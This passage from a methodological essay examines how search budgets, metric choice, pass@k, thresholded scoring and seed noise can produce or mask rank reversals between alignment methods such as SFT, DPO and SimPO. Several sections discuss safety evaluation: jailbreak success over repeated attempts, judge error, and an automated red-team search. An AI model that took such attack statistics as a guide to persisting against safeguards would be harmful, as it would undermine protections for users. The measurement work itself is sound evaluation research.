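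Equal numbers of trials also matter because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. In the 8B experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues planned 36 combinations of β and learning rate for NCA but only 7 for SimPO. If all the configurations of a method were equally good, the best of 36 would be about 2.1 run-to-run standard deviations above the average, and the best of 7 about 1.4. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the larger search would gain about 1.1 points more from luck. SimPO still beat NCA by 4.4 points, so the unequal search doesn't undermine that result, but it could easily reverse the ranking of a closer pair.

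The remedy is to use the search only to choose a configuration, then retrain it with new seeds and compare the new scores. A study that tries every combination of four learning rates and three values of β, then runs the best one with five new seeds, needs 17 runs per method and size, 12 of them for tuning. If the best learning rate is at the edge of the tested range, the researcher should extend the range for that method and count the extra trials.

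A researcher who has found a reversal at one shared learning rate can do a smaller check with eight more runs, training both methods at both sizes with three times that rate and with a third of it. In the invented example, these runs would complete the table and show that A wins at both sizes when each method has its best rate. With real, noisy scores, the researcher would still need to run new seeds at the selected rates before deciding whether the order reverses or stays the same.

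## Can the choice of metric change which method ranks first?

The choice of metric can change which method ranks first, even with the same model answers and no noise. Transforming each question's result before averaging can change the order, but rescaling the final scores never does.

### Rescaling the final scores

Applying the same increasing function, such as a logarithm, to every method's final score does not change their ranking. For example, perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token, so it always gives the same ranking as the average loss.

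Rescaling can, however, change whether the gap between two methods appears to shrink or grow with model size, even when their ranking stays the same. Suppose A answers 80% of harmful requests safely at the small size and B 70%, and the figures at the target size are 98% and 94%. A's lead shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4. But B gives 1.5 times as many unsafe answers as A at the small size and 3 times as many at the target size, so A's lead grows on a logarithmic scale of unsafe answers.

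*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) makes this point about memory experiments. In an invented example, the probability of a correct response fell faster over time in one condition than in another. Loftus then drew four increasing curves that could relate this probability to the quality of the stored information. Two preserved the interaction, one removed it, and one reversed it, so that information quality fell more slowly in the condition where the probability had fallen faster.

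Only crossover interactions remain no matter which increasing function is applied to the scores. Loftus's definition of a crossover is slightly broader than a rank reversal, because it includes cases where one method's score rises with model size and the other's falls, even if the same method always scores higher.

Three decades later, psychologists still largely overlooked this. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, classified 66 significant interactions from one year of a journal on aging and found only four that clearly could not be removed by rescaling. When they showed 100 students and researchers a removable interaction, only four recognized that rescaling could remove it. Researchers who claim that a gap shrinks or grows with model size should therefore state the scale, which they don't need to do when claiming a rank reversal.

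### Transforming each answer before averaging

The ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only if we apply the function after all the averaging. Suppose a test has two questions with two answer options each, and three methods give the right answers the following probabilities.

| Method | Question 1 | Question 2 | Mean probability | Accuracy | Mean log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.675 | 50% | −0.452 |
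| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.550 | 100% | −0.598 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.695 | 50% | −0.463 |

Each method ranks first on one metric. Accuracy counts an answer as right if its probability is above 0.5, so B gets full marks for two answers just above that threshold. A and C get no extra credit for being nearly certain on the first question. C beats A on mean probability but not on mean log probability, because the logarithm gives more weight to differences between low probabilities.

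All of these metrics are valid. Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right if it always gives its most likely answer. Mean probability is the share it gets right on average if it picks answers at random according to its probabilities. A developer whose product always uses the most likely answer should prefer B, and one whose product samples answers should prefer C.

A researcher can check whether the order of two methods depends on the choice of metric by sorting each method's per-question scores from highest to lowest and comparing them position by position. If A's score is at least as high as B's at every position, A does at least as well under every increasing function of the scores. Here A scores higher at the first position (0.90 against 0.55) but lower at the second (0.45 against 0.55), so B is ahead at any threshold between 0.45 and 0.55. With real scores, noise can also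 cause small differences at some positions.

### One attempt or many

The same problem arises in safety tests that allow repeated attempts. If a harmful request succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. This probability increases with p, but the researcher calculates it for each request before averaging, so it can rank two methods differently than the average of p does.

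Suppose that under method A, half the harmful requests succeed with probability 0.2 per attempt and the other half never succeed. Under method B, every request succeeds with probability 0.05. Suppose also that all these probabilities are ten times lower at the target size.

| Share of harmful requests that succeed | A, small size | B, small size | A, target size | B, target size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
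| On one attempt | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| At least once in 50 attempts | 50% | 92% | 32% | 22% |

At the small model size, method A fails more often than method B when the tester allows one attempt per request, but B fails more often with 13 or more attempts. All of A's failures occur on half of the requests, so more attempts can't raise its failure rate above 50%.

The table also shows a rank reversal under only one of the metrics. B is safer at both sizes on one attempt, but over 50 attempts A is safer at the small size and B at the target size, although both methods improved by the same factor. Varying the number of attempts between sizes also confounds the comparison. A researcher who used 50 attempts on the small model and one on the large model would also see A lose its lead, but could not tell how much of the change came from model size.

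Real failures are also concentrated on a minority of requests. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested two models on 5,694 safety prompts, first with 5 answers per prompt and then with 150.

| Model | Unsafe answers, 5 per prompt | Unsafe answers, 150 per prompt | Prompts with a failure, 5 answers | Prompts with a failure, 150 answers |
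|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.50% | 7.54% | 771 | 1,554 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.63% | 0.63% | 84 | 290 |

The rate of unsafe answers hardly changed, but the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. If every prompt had the same 7.54% chance of an unsafe answer from Qwen, nearly all would have failed at least once in 150 attempts, but only 27% did. Gemma was safer on both measures, but by different margins. Qwen gave 12 times as many unsafe answers but had only about 5 times as many prompts with a failure.

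Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that making a model's sampling more random can also affect the two measures differently. The average success rate on one attempt stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose. They liken comparing a one-attempt rate with a many-attempt rate to comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

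More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers will flag at least one of 50 answers for about 40% of requests, even if every answer is safe. In the study by Broadwater and Broadwater, the automatic judge agreed with a human rater on 80% of sampled answers, so some of the extra failures may be false alarms.

The right number of attempts depends on the threat. The one-attempt rate describes what happens when ordinary users each ask once, and the many-attempt rate is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve, though real attackers also adapt their requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both rates for an automated search for weaknesses. In several areas, including cybersecurity, individual attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could succeed in most scenarios.

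### Do reversals between few and many attempts hold up?

The best-known reversal of this kind concerns reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The usual metric is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained this way beat their base models at k = 1 but fell behind at large k. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

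Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether such crossings could be noise. The test works like the two-size test, with the number of attempts, k, in place of model size. A crossing counts as real only if the trained model is significantly ahead at some smaller k and significantly behind at some larger one. Scores at neighboring values of k reuse the same answers and are almost perfectly correlated, so Yang built one confidence band for the whole curve by randomly reweighting the problems many times.

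Only one of nine public models tested with typical limits on answer length met this standard, and it did so narrowly. None met it after correction for multiple tests. Four of the nine came from the study by Yue and colleagues.

The limit on answer length could change the result by itself. On the same 1,000 problems, one 1.5B model showed no crossing with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, a visible but nonsignificant crossing at 16,000, and a significant one at 32,000. The shortest limit cut off 31% of the base model's answers but only 12% of the trained model's. Cut-off answers usually counted as wrong, so part of the trained model's lead came from finishing more of its answers within the limit.

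With the longest limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two 1.5B models showed significant crossings at between about 10 and 60 attempts. Two 7B models showed no significant loss at any k. These results don't establish an effect of model size, because the models came from different training projects and the lack of a significant loss doesn't show that there was none.

Yang also ran a more controlled comparison of GRPO and SFT, starting both from the same 1.5B base model. All four versions of GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096, whereas SFT was ahead of the base model throughout. SFT was therefore ahead of GRPO at the larger numbers of attempts.

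The cause resembles the one in the invented safety example. Reinforcement learning had very different effects on problems that were equally hard for the base model. For example, one base model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Across the models Yang analyzed, 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could sometimes solve became unsolvable after training, and these problems accounted for the whole deficit at large k.

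Estimating pass@k doesn't require a separate experiment for each k. If a model gives n answers to a problem and c are correct, an unbiased estimate for any k up to n is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. With one correct answer in 100, the estimate is 1% for k = 1 and 50% for k = 50. Verma recommends using pass@1 for claims about reliability and pass@k for claims about what a model is able to do, without switching silently between them. For a given amount of compute, Yang found that adding problems increases statistical power far more than adding attempts per problem.

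*What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) points out that an improvement in pass@k doesn't show that training preserved everything the starting model could do. But pass@k may be useful for choosing between intermediate models. High scores after SFT can be misleading about performance after subsequent reinforcement learning, according to *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), which proposes choosing the SFT model with the best pass@k at large k, even when the final goal is a high pass@1.

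### Does a steadier metric lead to better decisions?

A metric with less noise usually makes small experiments more informative, but only if it measures the right thing. *Signal and Noise* provides the most systematic evidence, using the 25 data recipes from DataDecide. It defines two quantities for each benchmark:

- Signal is the difference between the highest and lowest scores among models of similar size, divided by their average score.
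- Noise is the standard deviation of a model's score over the last few checkpoints of training, divided by the average of those scores.

Neither quantity alone predicted decision accuracy well, but their ratio correlated with it at 0.79 across benchmarks. To compare checkpoint noise with variation between seeds, the study also trained ten 1B models with different initializations and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with more checkpoint noise also varied more across initializations and data orders (R² of 0.82 and 0.86).

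The study then replaced each benchmark's usual metric with bits per byte. This is the negative log probability of the correct answer in bits, divided by the answer's length in bytes, so lower is better. The table shows the ratio for 1B models and the decision accuracy of 150M models in predicting the order at 1B.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual metric | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual metric | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
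|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH (harder mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 5.5 | 41.9 | 68.7% | 65.7% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 3.6 | 2.5 | 64.7% | 55.0% |

Decision accuracy improved on most benchmarks, with the largest gains on those where small models can solve hardly any problems. But a higher ratio does not guarantee higher decision accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, the ratio rose almost eightfold while decision accuracy fell slightly.

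The study measured these gains using the same metric at both sizes. The 76.7% for GSM8K therefore means that bits per byte at 150M usually predicted which recipe would have the better bits per byte at 1B. It doesn't show that the same recipe would solve more problems. In DataDecide, continuous metrics failed to predict which recipe would solve more problems on two mathematics benchmarks.

Suppose metric X at the small size has a noise-free tau of 0.9 with the behavior of interest at the target size, but noise flips 25% of pairs. Metric Y has a noise-free tau of only 0.4, but noise flips just 2% of pairs. If there is no noise at the target size, the earlier formula gives an expected tau of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for X and 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.38 for Y, which correspond to decision accuracies of 73% and 69%. More seeds could raise decision accuracy toward 95% for X but only toward 70% for Y.

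Bits per byte could be particularly misleading for comparing alignment methods. SFT tends to score well when the reference answers resemble its training examples. DPO, like other pairwise methods, can lower the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers while the model's behavior improves. A DPO model that refuses a dangerous request in its own words could score worse than an SFT model that assigns high probability to the reference refusal but sometimes complies.

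A judge's errors can similarly favor one method. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both truly fail 50% of the time. The judge is right about 80% of each system's answers, but it makes more false alarms on the first and misses more failures on the second, so the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. The definition of success can also change the ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared eight attack methods in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* and found that the method ranked first under one definition ranked last under another, though they used only 50 requests and did not test for significance.

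It therefore seems safer to try reducing the noise in the metric of interest before replacing it. One option is to average scores over the last few checkpoints. In predictions from 60M to 1B models, averaging at both sizes raised decision accuracy for the average of all 30 benchmarks from 62% to 77% with the usual metrics, though accuracy on most individual benchmarks changed by less than 2 points. If a substitute is still necessary, the researcher can use existing models to test whether ranking methods by the substitute at the small size gives the same order as ranking them by the actual behavior at the target size.

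A good ratio at one model size also doesn't guarantee a good one at another. On SocialIQA, the ratio fell from 8.7 for models of about 1.5B parameters to 2.0 at 32B, while on a set of 500 harder mathematics problems it rose from 0.9 to 4.3.

### Naming one primary metric in advance

A researcher who chooses the metric after seeing the results can usually find one that favors their preferred method. If two methods are equally good and a study uses five independent metrics, a given method has a 97% chance of leading on at least one, and a 23% chance of leading significantly on at least one in a one-sided test at the 5% level. Metrics calculated from the same answers are correlated, which lowers these figures but doesn't remove the problem. Picking the metric with the highest signal-to-noise ratio is no better if the signal comes from the methods being compared, because with two methods the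 signal is the size of the gap between them.

The study should therefore name one primary metric before training begins, based on the decision it is meant to inform. The description needs enough detail to fix the calculation:

- the number of attempts per question, and how the model samples its answers
- the limit on answer length, and the treatment of unfinished answers
- the rule or judge that decides whether an answer counts, including how strictly it treats formatting
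- the order of the steps, such as whether thresholding comes before or after averaging

These choices should be the same for both methods and at every model size. A thresholded metric can make steady progress across sizes look like a sudden jump.

The researcher then tests for a rank reversal on the primary metric and also reports the order under the other metrics. If the orders differ, the researcher should say what each metric measures. In the invented safety example, a researcher whose primary metric allows the attacker one attempt would report that B is safer at both sizes, and add that A is safer at the small size against an attacker who tries 50 times.

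## When is a sudden jump with model size produced by the scoring?

Scoring can produce a sudden jump when it gives no credit for partial success. Even if models improve steadily with size, the score then stays near zero for small models and rises steeply for larger ones. The same scoring can hide a rank reversal, because two methods that both score near zero look equal.

### Floor and ceiling effects

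Exact match counts an answer as right only if every token matches the reference answer. If an answer has 20 tokens, and each is right with probability p independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p²⁰. As p rises from 0.90 to 0.95 to 0.99, the exact-match score rises from 12% to 36% to 82%. A 9-point gain in per-token accuracy therefore raises the exact-match score by 70 points.

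The following invented example applies this to two alignment methods.

| Score | A, small size | B, small size | Gap | A, target size | B, target size | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens right | 80% | 82% | −2 | 97% | 96% | +1 |
| Exact match, 20 tokens | 1.2% | 1.9% | −0.7 | 54% | 44% | +10 |

The order reverses in both rows, but a reader who sees only exact match will probably conclude that the methods were equally poor at the small size and that A's advantage appeared suddenly. This is because the slope of p²⁰ is 20p¹⁹, so a 1-point gap in per-token accuracy becomes a gap in exact match of about 0.3 points when p is 0.80 and 11 points when p is 0.97.

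This floor effect also makes the reversal harder to detect. Suppose each method answers 500 questions at each size, and ignore seed noise. With exact match, B's lead at the small size is only about 1 standard error, so the two-size test doesn't detect the reversal. When the same answers are scored token by token, B leads by 3.6 standard errors at the small size and A leads by 3.8 at the target size, so the test does detect it. With exact match, an 80% chance of detecting B's lead would require about 3,400 questions at the small size.

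Gaps between methods also shrink when scores are near 100%. Suppose the probabilities in the first row are instead the chance p that a model refuses a harmful request on one attempt. The chance that it complies at least once in 20 independent attempts is 1 − p²⁰. At the small size this is 98.8% for A and 98.1% for B, so both methods look useless. At the target size it is 46% for A and 56% for B, so A again seems to gain a sudden lead.

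A test that is too easy has a similar ceiling. If A refuses 99.6% of 500 harmful requests and B refuses 99.2%, B fails twice as often, but that is only four failures against two. A tie at a floor or ceiling is therefore no evidence that the order is stable.

Scoring can produce a jump even when the answer is a single token. On a question with two options, the score changes from 0 to 1 when the probability of the right option passes 50%. Suppose these probabilities are normally distributed across questions with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If their average rises from 45% to 55%, accuracy rises from 16% to 84%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score improves smoothly but the benchmark records only whether it has passed a threshold.

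### The "mirage" argument

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it, larger ones have it, and the trend among small models would not have predicted the change. An early example is three-digit addition, for which Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) cite accuracies of 1% at 6B parameters, 8% at 13B and 80% at 175B in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*.

Part of this jump could come from the scoring. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the accuracies correspond to getting 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. Exact match improved by about 21 points per tenfold increase in size between the first two models and by about 64 between the last two. Per-digit accuracy improved by about 64 points and then 44 per tenfold increase, so its progress slowed.

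Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring produces many reported jumps. They start from the common finding that loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of getting one token right is e^(−loss), so the probability of getting L tokens right is about e^(−L × loss). If the loss falls from 0.4 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 at equal steps in the logarithm of model size, exact-match accuracy on a 20-token answer rises from 0.03% to 1.8%, 14% and 37%.

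They supported the argument with four kinds of evidence:

- They collected answers from GPT-3 models of four sizes on two arithmetic tasks. Accuracy jumped when the answer had four or five digits. The same answers improved smoothly when scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to correct an answer.
- With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the formula predicts.
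- On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the jumps in a hand-labeled list occurred under just two metrics: exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. For one model family, LaMDA, jumps in multiple-choice accuracy disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.
- They created jumps in image models on purpose. The error of networks that reconstruct pictures fell smoothly with size, but the share of pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly.

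Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that some reported emergent abilities appear to be products of the analysis, but they state that they are not claiming language models cannot have such abilities. They also acknowledge that tokens are not independent and that the best metric may depend on what people want from a model.

The assumption that tasks in a chain succeed independently can fail badly when the chain is long. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on chains of dependent software tasks, reports that GPT-5.5 completed individual tasks 94.9% of the time. Under independence, its success rate on chains of 20 would be about 35%, but the observed rate was 72.7%. Two likely reasons are that the grading of a chain skips some of the checks each separate task has to pass, and that the model has real competence on long tasks. A researcher should therefore measure partial success directly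 instead of taking the 20th root of an exact-match score.

Berti and colleagues raise several objections to the mirage argument. Token edit distance may be a poor measure of arithmetic, since an answer of 2724 instead of 9724 needs only one edit but is off by 7,000. The plots with extra test questions use a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. They also consider the emergence score cutoff of 100 too strict, since a model family scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% at four sizes would get only 8.5.

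These objections weaken the claim that the jumps vanish, but they leave the arithmetic of p²⁰ intact.

### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

Changing the metric does not remove every jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, followed models of 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters through pretraining. On MMLU, a set of Chinese examinations and school mathematics problems, all three models scored at chance until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. Models with the same loss scored similarly, whatever their size.

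On the two examination benchmarks, the average probability of the right option also stayed flat until the same point. The Brier score is weaker evidence, because it was already improving before the threshold. Du and colleagues reply that a better Brier score doesn't always mean better performance on the task, since a model can improve its score by spreading its probability evenly instead of concentrating it on wrong options, without answering more questions correctly.

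Berti and colleagues describe further evidence on both sides. In a 2025 study, Gu and colleagues trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. How well the models learned the biographies changed sharply with model size, even when measured by loss. Sun and Wang analyzed thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them, but pooling so many different models could hide a jump within one family.

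Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the choice of metric explains some jumps but not all. This seems right, so a continuous score can't always make a comparison on small models informative. If the small models lack an ability entirely, the researcher needs a larger model or an easier test of the same ability.

### When training runs fall into two clusters

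Training runs at the same model size can also split into successes and failures. With only one run per size, the score jumps whenever the runs at neighboring sizes fall into different groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models, with 200 seeds per size, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, some runs generalized well and others poorly, with few in between. The most common result jumped at a certain size, but the share of successful runs and their average accuracy mostly rose gradually.

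They repeated the experiment with pretrained Qwen2.5 models, after resetting the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then trained the models on a mixture of 90% news text and 10% MMLU questions, with 80 seeds. At 0.5B parameters, one cluster of runs scored near 0% on MMLU because the models didn't answer in the multiple-choice format, and another scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The 1.5B runs all scored around 25% or higher.

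At 0.5B, the clusters also appeared in the loss on MMLU, where a test for more than one peak was significant (p < 0.001), so they were not caused by counting answers as right or wrong. In some other settings, clusters appeared in the loss but not in accuracy. The distribution of the language models' training loss had a single smooth peak, so a normal-looking training curve does not rule out a failed run.

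These models are small or partly reset, and the experiments don't compare alignment methods. But ordinary fine-tuning can fail similarly. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) reports that most runs of a fine-tuning recipe produce a working model, while some fall to chance performance. The Greek fine-tuning study described earlier may be another case.

When scores fall into two clusters, a mean over three seeds is very unstable. Suppose two methods are identical, and each run scores either 80% or 20% with equal probability. The mean of three runs can only be 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. The two methods' means will differ by at least 20 points in 69% of comparisons at one size. In 24% of studies with two sizes, one method will lead at the small size and the other at the target size.

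Three runs can also miss the failures. If a method fails 30% of the time, there is a 34% chance that all three runs succeed, and the study then reports a high mean with a small standard deviation. Three successes out of three are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%.

Mean accuracy can fall as models grow, even while the successful runs improve, if fewer runs succeed. Zhao and colleagues saw this in one of their tasks, counting, as they widened the network over part of the range. The next example is invented and assumes that failed runs score 20%. It shows how this effect could change the order of two methods.

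| | A, small size | B, small size | A, target size | B, target size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that succeed | 90% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Average score of successful runs | 80% | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Average score of all runs | 74% | 60% | 55% | 68% |

The reversal in the overall averages is real and happens because A becomes less reliable to train. Whether this matters depends on how many training runs the developer can afford at the target size. With one run, B scores 13 points higher on average. With three runs, the developer can keep the best model, and the expected score is 81% for A and 80% for B.

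A study should therefore report the share of successful runs, the average score among them, and every individual score. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), for example, lists the perplexities of eight language models that differed only in their seeds. Five reached between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The paper separated the failures by quality alone before calculating its main measure.

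Like the primary metric, the success threshold should be set before training. It takes many runs to establish a difference in success rates. If A succeeds in 9 of 10 runs and B in 6 of 10, Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.15.

### How to check a jump

Suppose method A's lead seems to appear suddenly between two sizes. The following checks help to find out why:

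1. Score the saved answers with a continuous metric, such as the share of tokens right or the probability of the right answer. If the gap now changes gradually, the scoring probably produced the jump. Zhao's monograph also recommends scoring easy and hard questions separately, because a mixture of the two can stay flat and then rise even if each part follows a simpler trend.
2. Add model sizes between the two. A steady rise looks like a jump when the sizes are far apart, as they are between the 13B and 175B models in the addition example.
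3. Use more questions where scores are close to zero. A method with a true success rate of 0.1% will get no answers right on a 500-question test 61% of the time, and even a score of zero is compatible with a rate of up to 0.6%. Another option is to sample many answers per question. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, an evaluation that can measure very low success rates on individual questions.
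4. Train more seeds at the sizes on either side of the jump, and plot all the scores. Two clusters whose shares change gradually would explain a jump that survives the first three checks. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't help, because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, it produces unrelated initial values in models of different sizes.

The first and third checks need no new training, so a researcher with a small budget can do both before adding model sizes. A continuous score is useful only if it tracks the behavior of interest, and for alignment methods it can fail to do so, as the previous section describes. If the jump remains after all four checks, the methods may really differ in how they respond to scale.

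### When the threshold is the right score

A thresholded metric can still be the right basis for a decision. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number doesn't reach the right account, and a program that fails one essential test may be useless. If users need all 20 steps to be right, the 54% and 44% in the first example are the success rates they will experience, and A's 10-point lead at the target size is a real advantage for them.

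Token-level scores can make such a difference seem trivial. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. If steps are independent and equally difficult, a model with accuracy p per step succeeds at least half the time on tasks of up to ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 68 steps at 99% accuracy and 138 at 99.5%. The paper also finds that real models don't keep a constant accuracy over a long task and may correct their own mistakes, so these lengths are only illustrations.

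If a product needs complete answers, the researcher can use exact match as the primary metric at the target size and a continuous score to compare the small models. In the example, exact match would correctly favor A for the large model. The continuous score would show B ahead at the small size, so a developer who relied on the small models would have chosen the wrong method.

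## How well does a reported reversal among SFT, DPO and SimPO hold up?

The reversal reported in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* only partly holds up. Li found that SFT beat DPO on mathematics problems at 1.5B parameters and lost to it at 7B. This crossover appears under both of the paper's scoring rules and would probably persist across random seeds, though Li did not measure seed noise at 7B. The more striking claim, that SimPO goes from worst to best, depends on how the scorer parses the models' answers. The training technique also changed at 7B, so the experiments don't show that model size caused either result.

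Li reports the scores and their standard deviations. We calculated the tau values, noise limits, standard errors and power figures below from those numbers, except where the text credits them to Li.

### What Li compared

Li trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters on the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K and tested them on its 1,319 test problems. The project included about 240 runs, but 100 of these compared versions of DPO at 1.5B, and about 50 more tested the effect of individual settings. The ranking at 7B comes from one distinct model per method.

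Li ran five offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of answers, at both 1.5B and 7B: SFT, DPO, SimPO, IPO and KTO. IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared one, and KTO learns from answers labeled good or bad instead of from pairs. SGRPO, a form of GRPO, had the highest score at 1.5B (58.0%), but Li did not run it at 3B or 7B.

The table gives the original scores in percent, with ranks in brackets. Strict matching accepts an answer only in the required format, and flexible matching looks for a number anywhere in the output.

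| Method | 1.5B, strict | 1.5B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 (1) | 55.57 (1) | 76.42 (5) | 80.29 (5) |
| IPO | 52.39 (2) | 52.31 (2) | 81.35 (3) | 83.09 (2) |
| KTO | 51.71 (3) | 51.18 (3) | 80.21 (4) | 82.49 (3) |
| DPO | 51.18 (4) | 49.81 (4) | 83.85 (2) | 84.99 (1) |
| SimPO | 43.44 (5) | 43.06 (5) | 85.82 (1) | 80.97 (4) |

Li's main results use strict matching. Before SFT, the 1.5B model scored 31.16% and the 7B model scored 75.82%. SFT added more than 23 points at 1.5B but only 0.6 at 7B.

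SFT and the preference methods also differ in their training data, although Li describes the design as varying only the loss function. SFT imitates the benchmark's reference solutions, while the preference methods learn from pairs of model-generated answers. A 7B model that already solves three quarters of the problems may have little to learn from the reference solutions, which would be a plausible reason for a true crossover.

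### The order depends on how answers are read

With strict matching, nine of the ten pairs of methods change order between 1.5B and 7B, so tau is −0.8. Li calls this a complete reversal, though IPO stays ahead of KTO. With flexible matching, six pairs change order and tau is −0.2. Two unrelated rankings of five methods would give a tau of −0.2 or lower 41% of the time.

SimPO accounts for most of the difference, because flexible matching puts it fourth at 7B. DPO overtakes SFT under both rules, but its lead at 7B shrinks from 7.4 points under strict matching to 4.7 under flexible matching, so more than a third of the strict-matching lead comes from differences in how the models present their answers.

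Li acknowledges that formatting contributes to the reversal, and uses the strict score minus the flexible score to measure how well a method teaches the required format. By that measure, SimPO does best at 7B, at +4.9 points. But the two scores would be equal if every response ended with a perfectly formatted answer. The strict score can be higher only if flexible matching extracts the wrong answer from some responses where strict matching extracts the right one.

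*vSkipper* (2026) shows how this happens with the same evaluation software. Strict matching looks for a number directly after the marker "####", and flexible matching takes the last number in the output. The modified model added a line such as "Confidence: 95%" after its answer, so flexible matching took 95 as the answer. Strict matching rejected about a fifth of the original model's answers because the marker was missing or was followed by something else, such as a dollar sign. The modified model therefore scored 5.5 points below the original under flexible matching and 5.3 points above it under strict matching.

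SimPO's flexible score is therefore probably too low, as is SFT's strict score. *vSkipper* addresses this by using strict matching when it finds an answer and flexible matching otherwise. Under this combined rule, SimPO would score at least 85.8%, because every answer that strict matching counts as right stays right. DPO would probably score close to 85% or higher. We can't tell from the published totals which of the two would score higher.

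Extraction rules can matter even more than this. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three rules to the same saved GSM8K answers from an 8B model. Taking the last number gave 90.4%, requiring the marker gave 87.9%, and a looser rule based on phrases and equals signs gave 54.6%.

### How much seed noise would undo the crossover?

Li discovered that changing the seed had almost no effect on the offline runs. The software component that distributes training data among GPUs also shuffles it, using a separate seed that defaults to 0, according to PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.data.distributed*. Li's framework never passed it the run's seed, so every run of a method saw the data in the same order. DPO at 1.5B, for example, scored 51.18% with each of three seeds. The "±0.0" beside several of the 7B scores comes from this bug and does not measure their precision.

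After fixing the bug, Li trained three new runs of each offline method at 1.5B.

| Method at 1.5B | Original score | Corrected runs | Mean | Li's standard deviation | Sample standard deviation (our calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90, 55.19, 53.98 | 54.36 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54, 52.16, 52.01 | 52.24 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33, 53.22, 48.90 | 51.15 | 1.77 | 2.17 |
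| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58, 49.43, 48.22 | 49.08 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85, 38.06, 41.09 | 38.67 | 1.78 | 2.18 |

The last two columns differ because Li divided the squared deviations by the number of runs, n, instead of n − 1. Dividing by n gives too small an estimate of the run-to-run standard deviation, especially with few runs. (Li's figure for SGRPO, 0.57, does use n − 1.)

The corrected runs keep the order of the five methods, and SFT leads DPO by an average of 5.3 points, almost nine standard errors if we count only seed noise. The small-size half of the crossover is therefore secure. But the original DPO and SimPO scores were both higher than all three of their corrected runs, and SimPO's was 4.8 points above its corrected mean. A single data order can evidently give quite unrepresentative scores, and all the 7B scores come from the same default seed as those original scores.

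Li made no corrected runs at 7B, so the next table repeats the calculation from the Beacon example. It gives the largest run-to-run standard deviation σ at which each lead would still pass the one-sided test.

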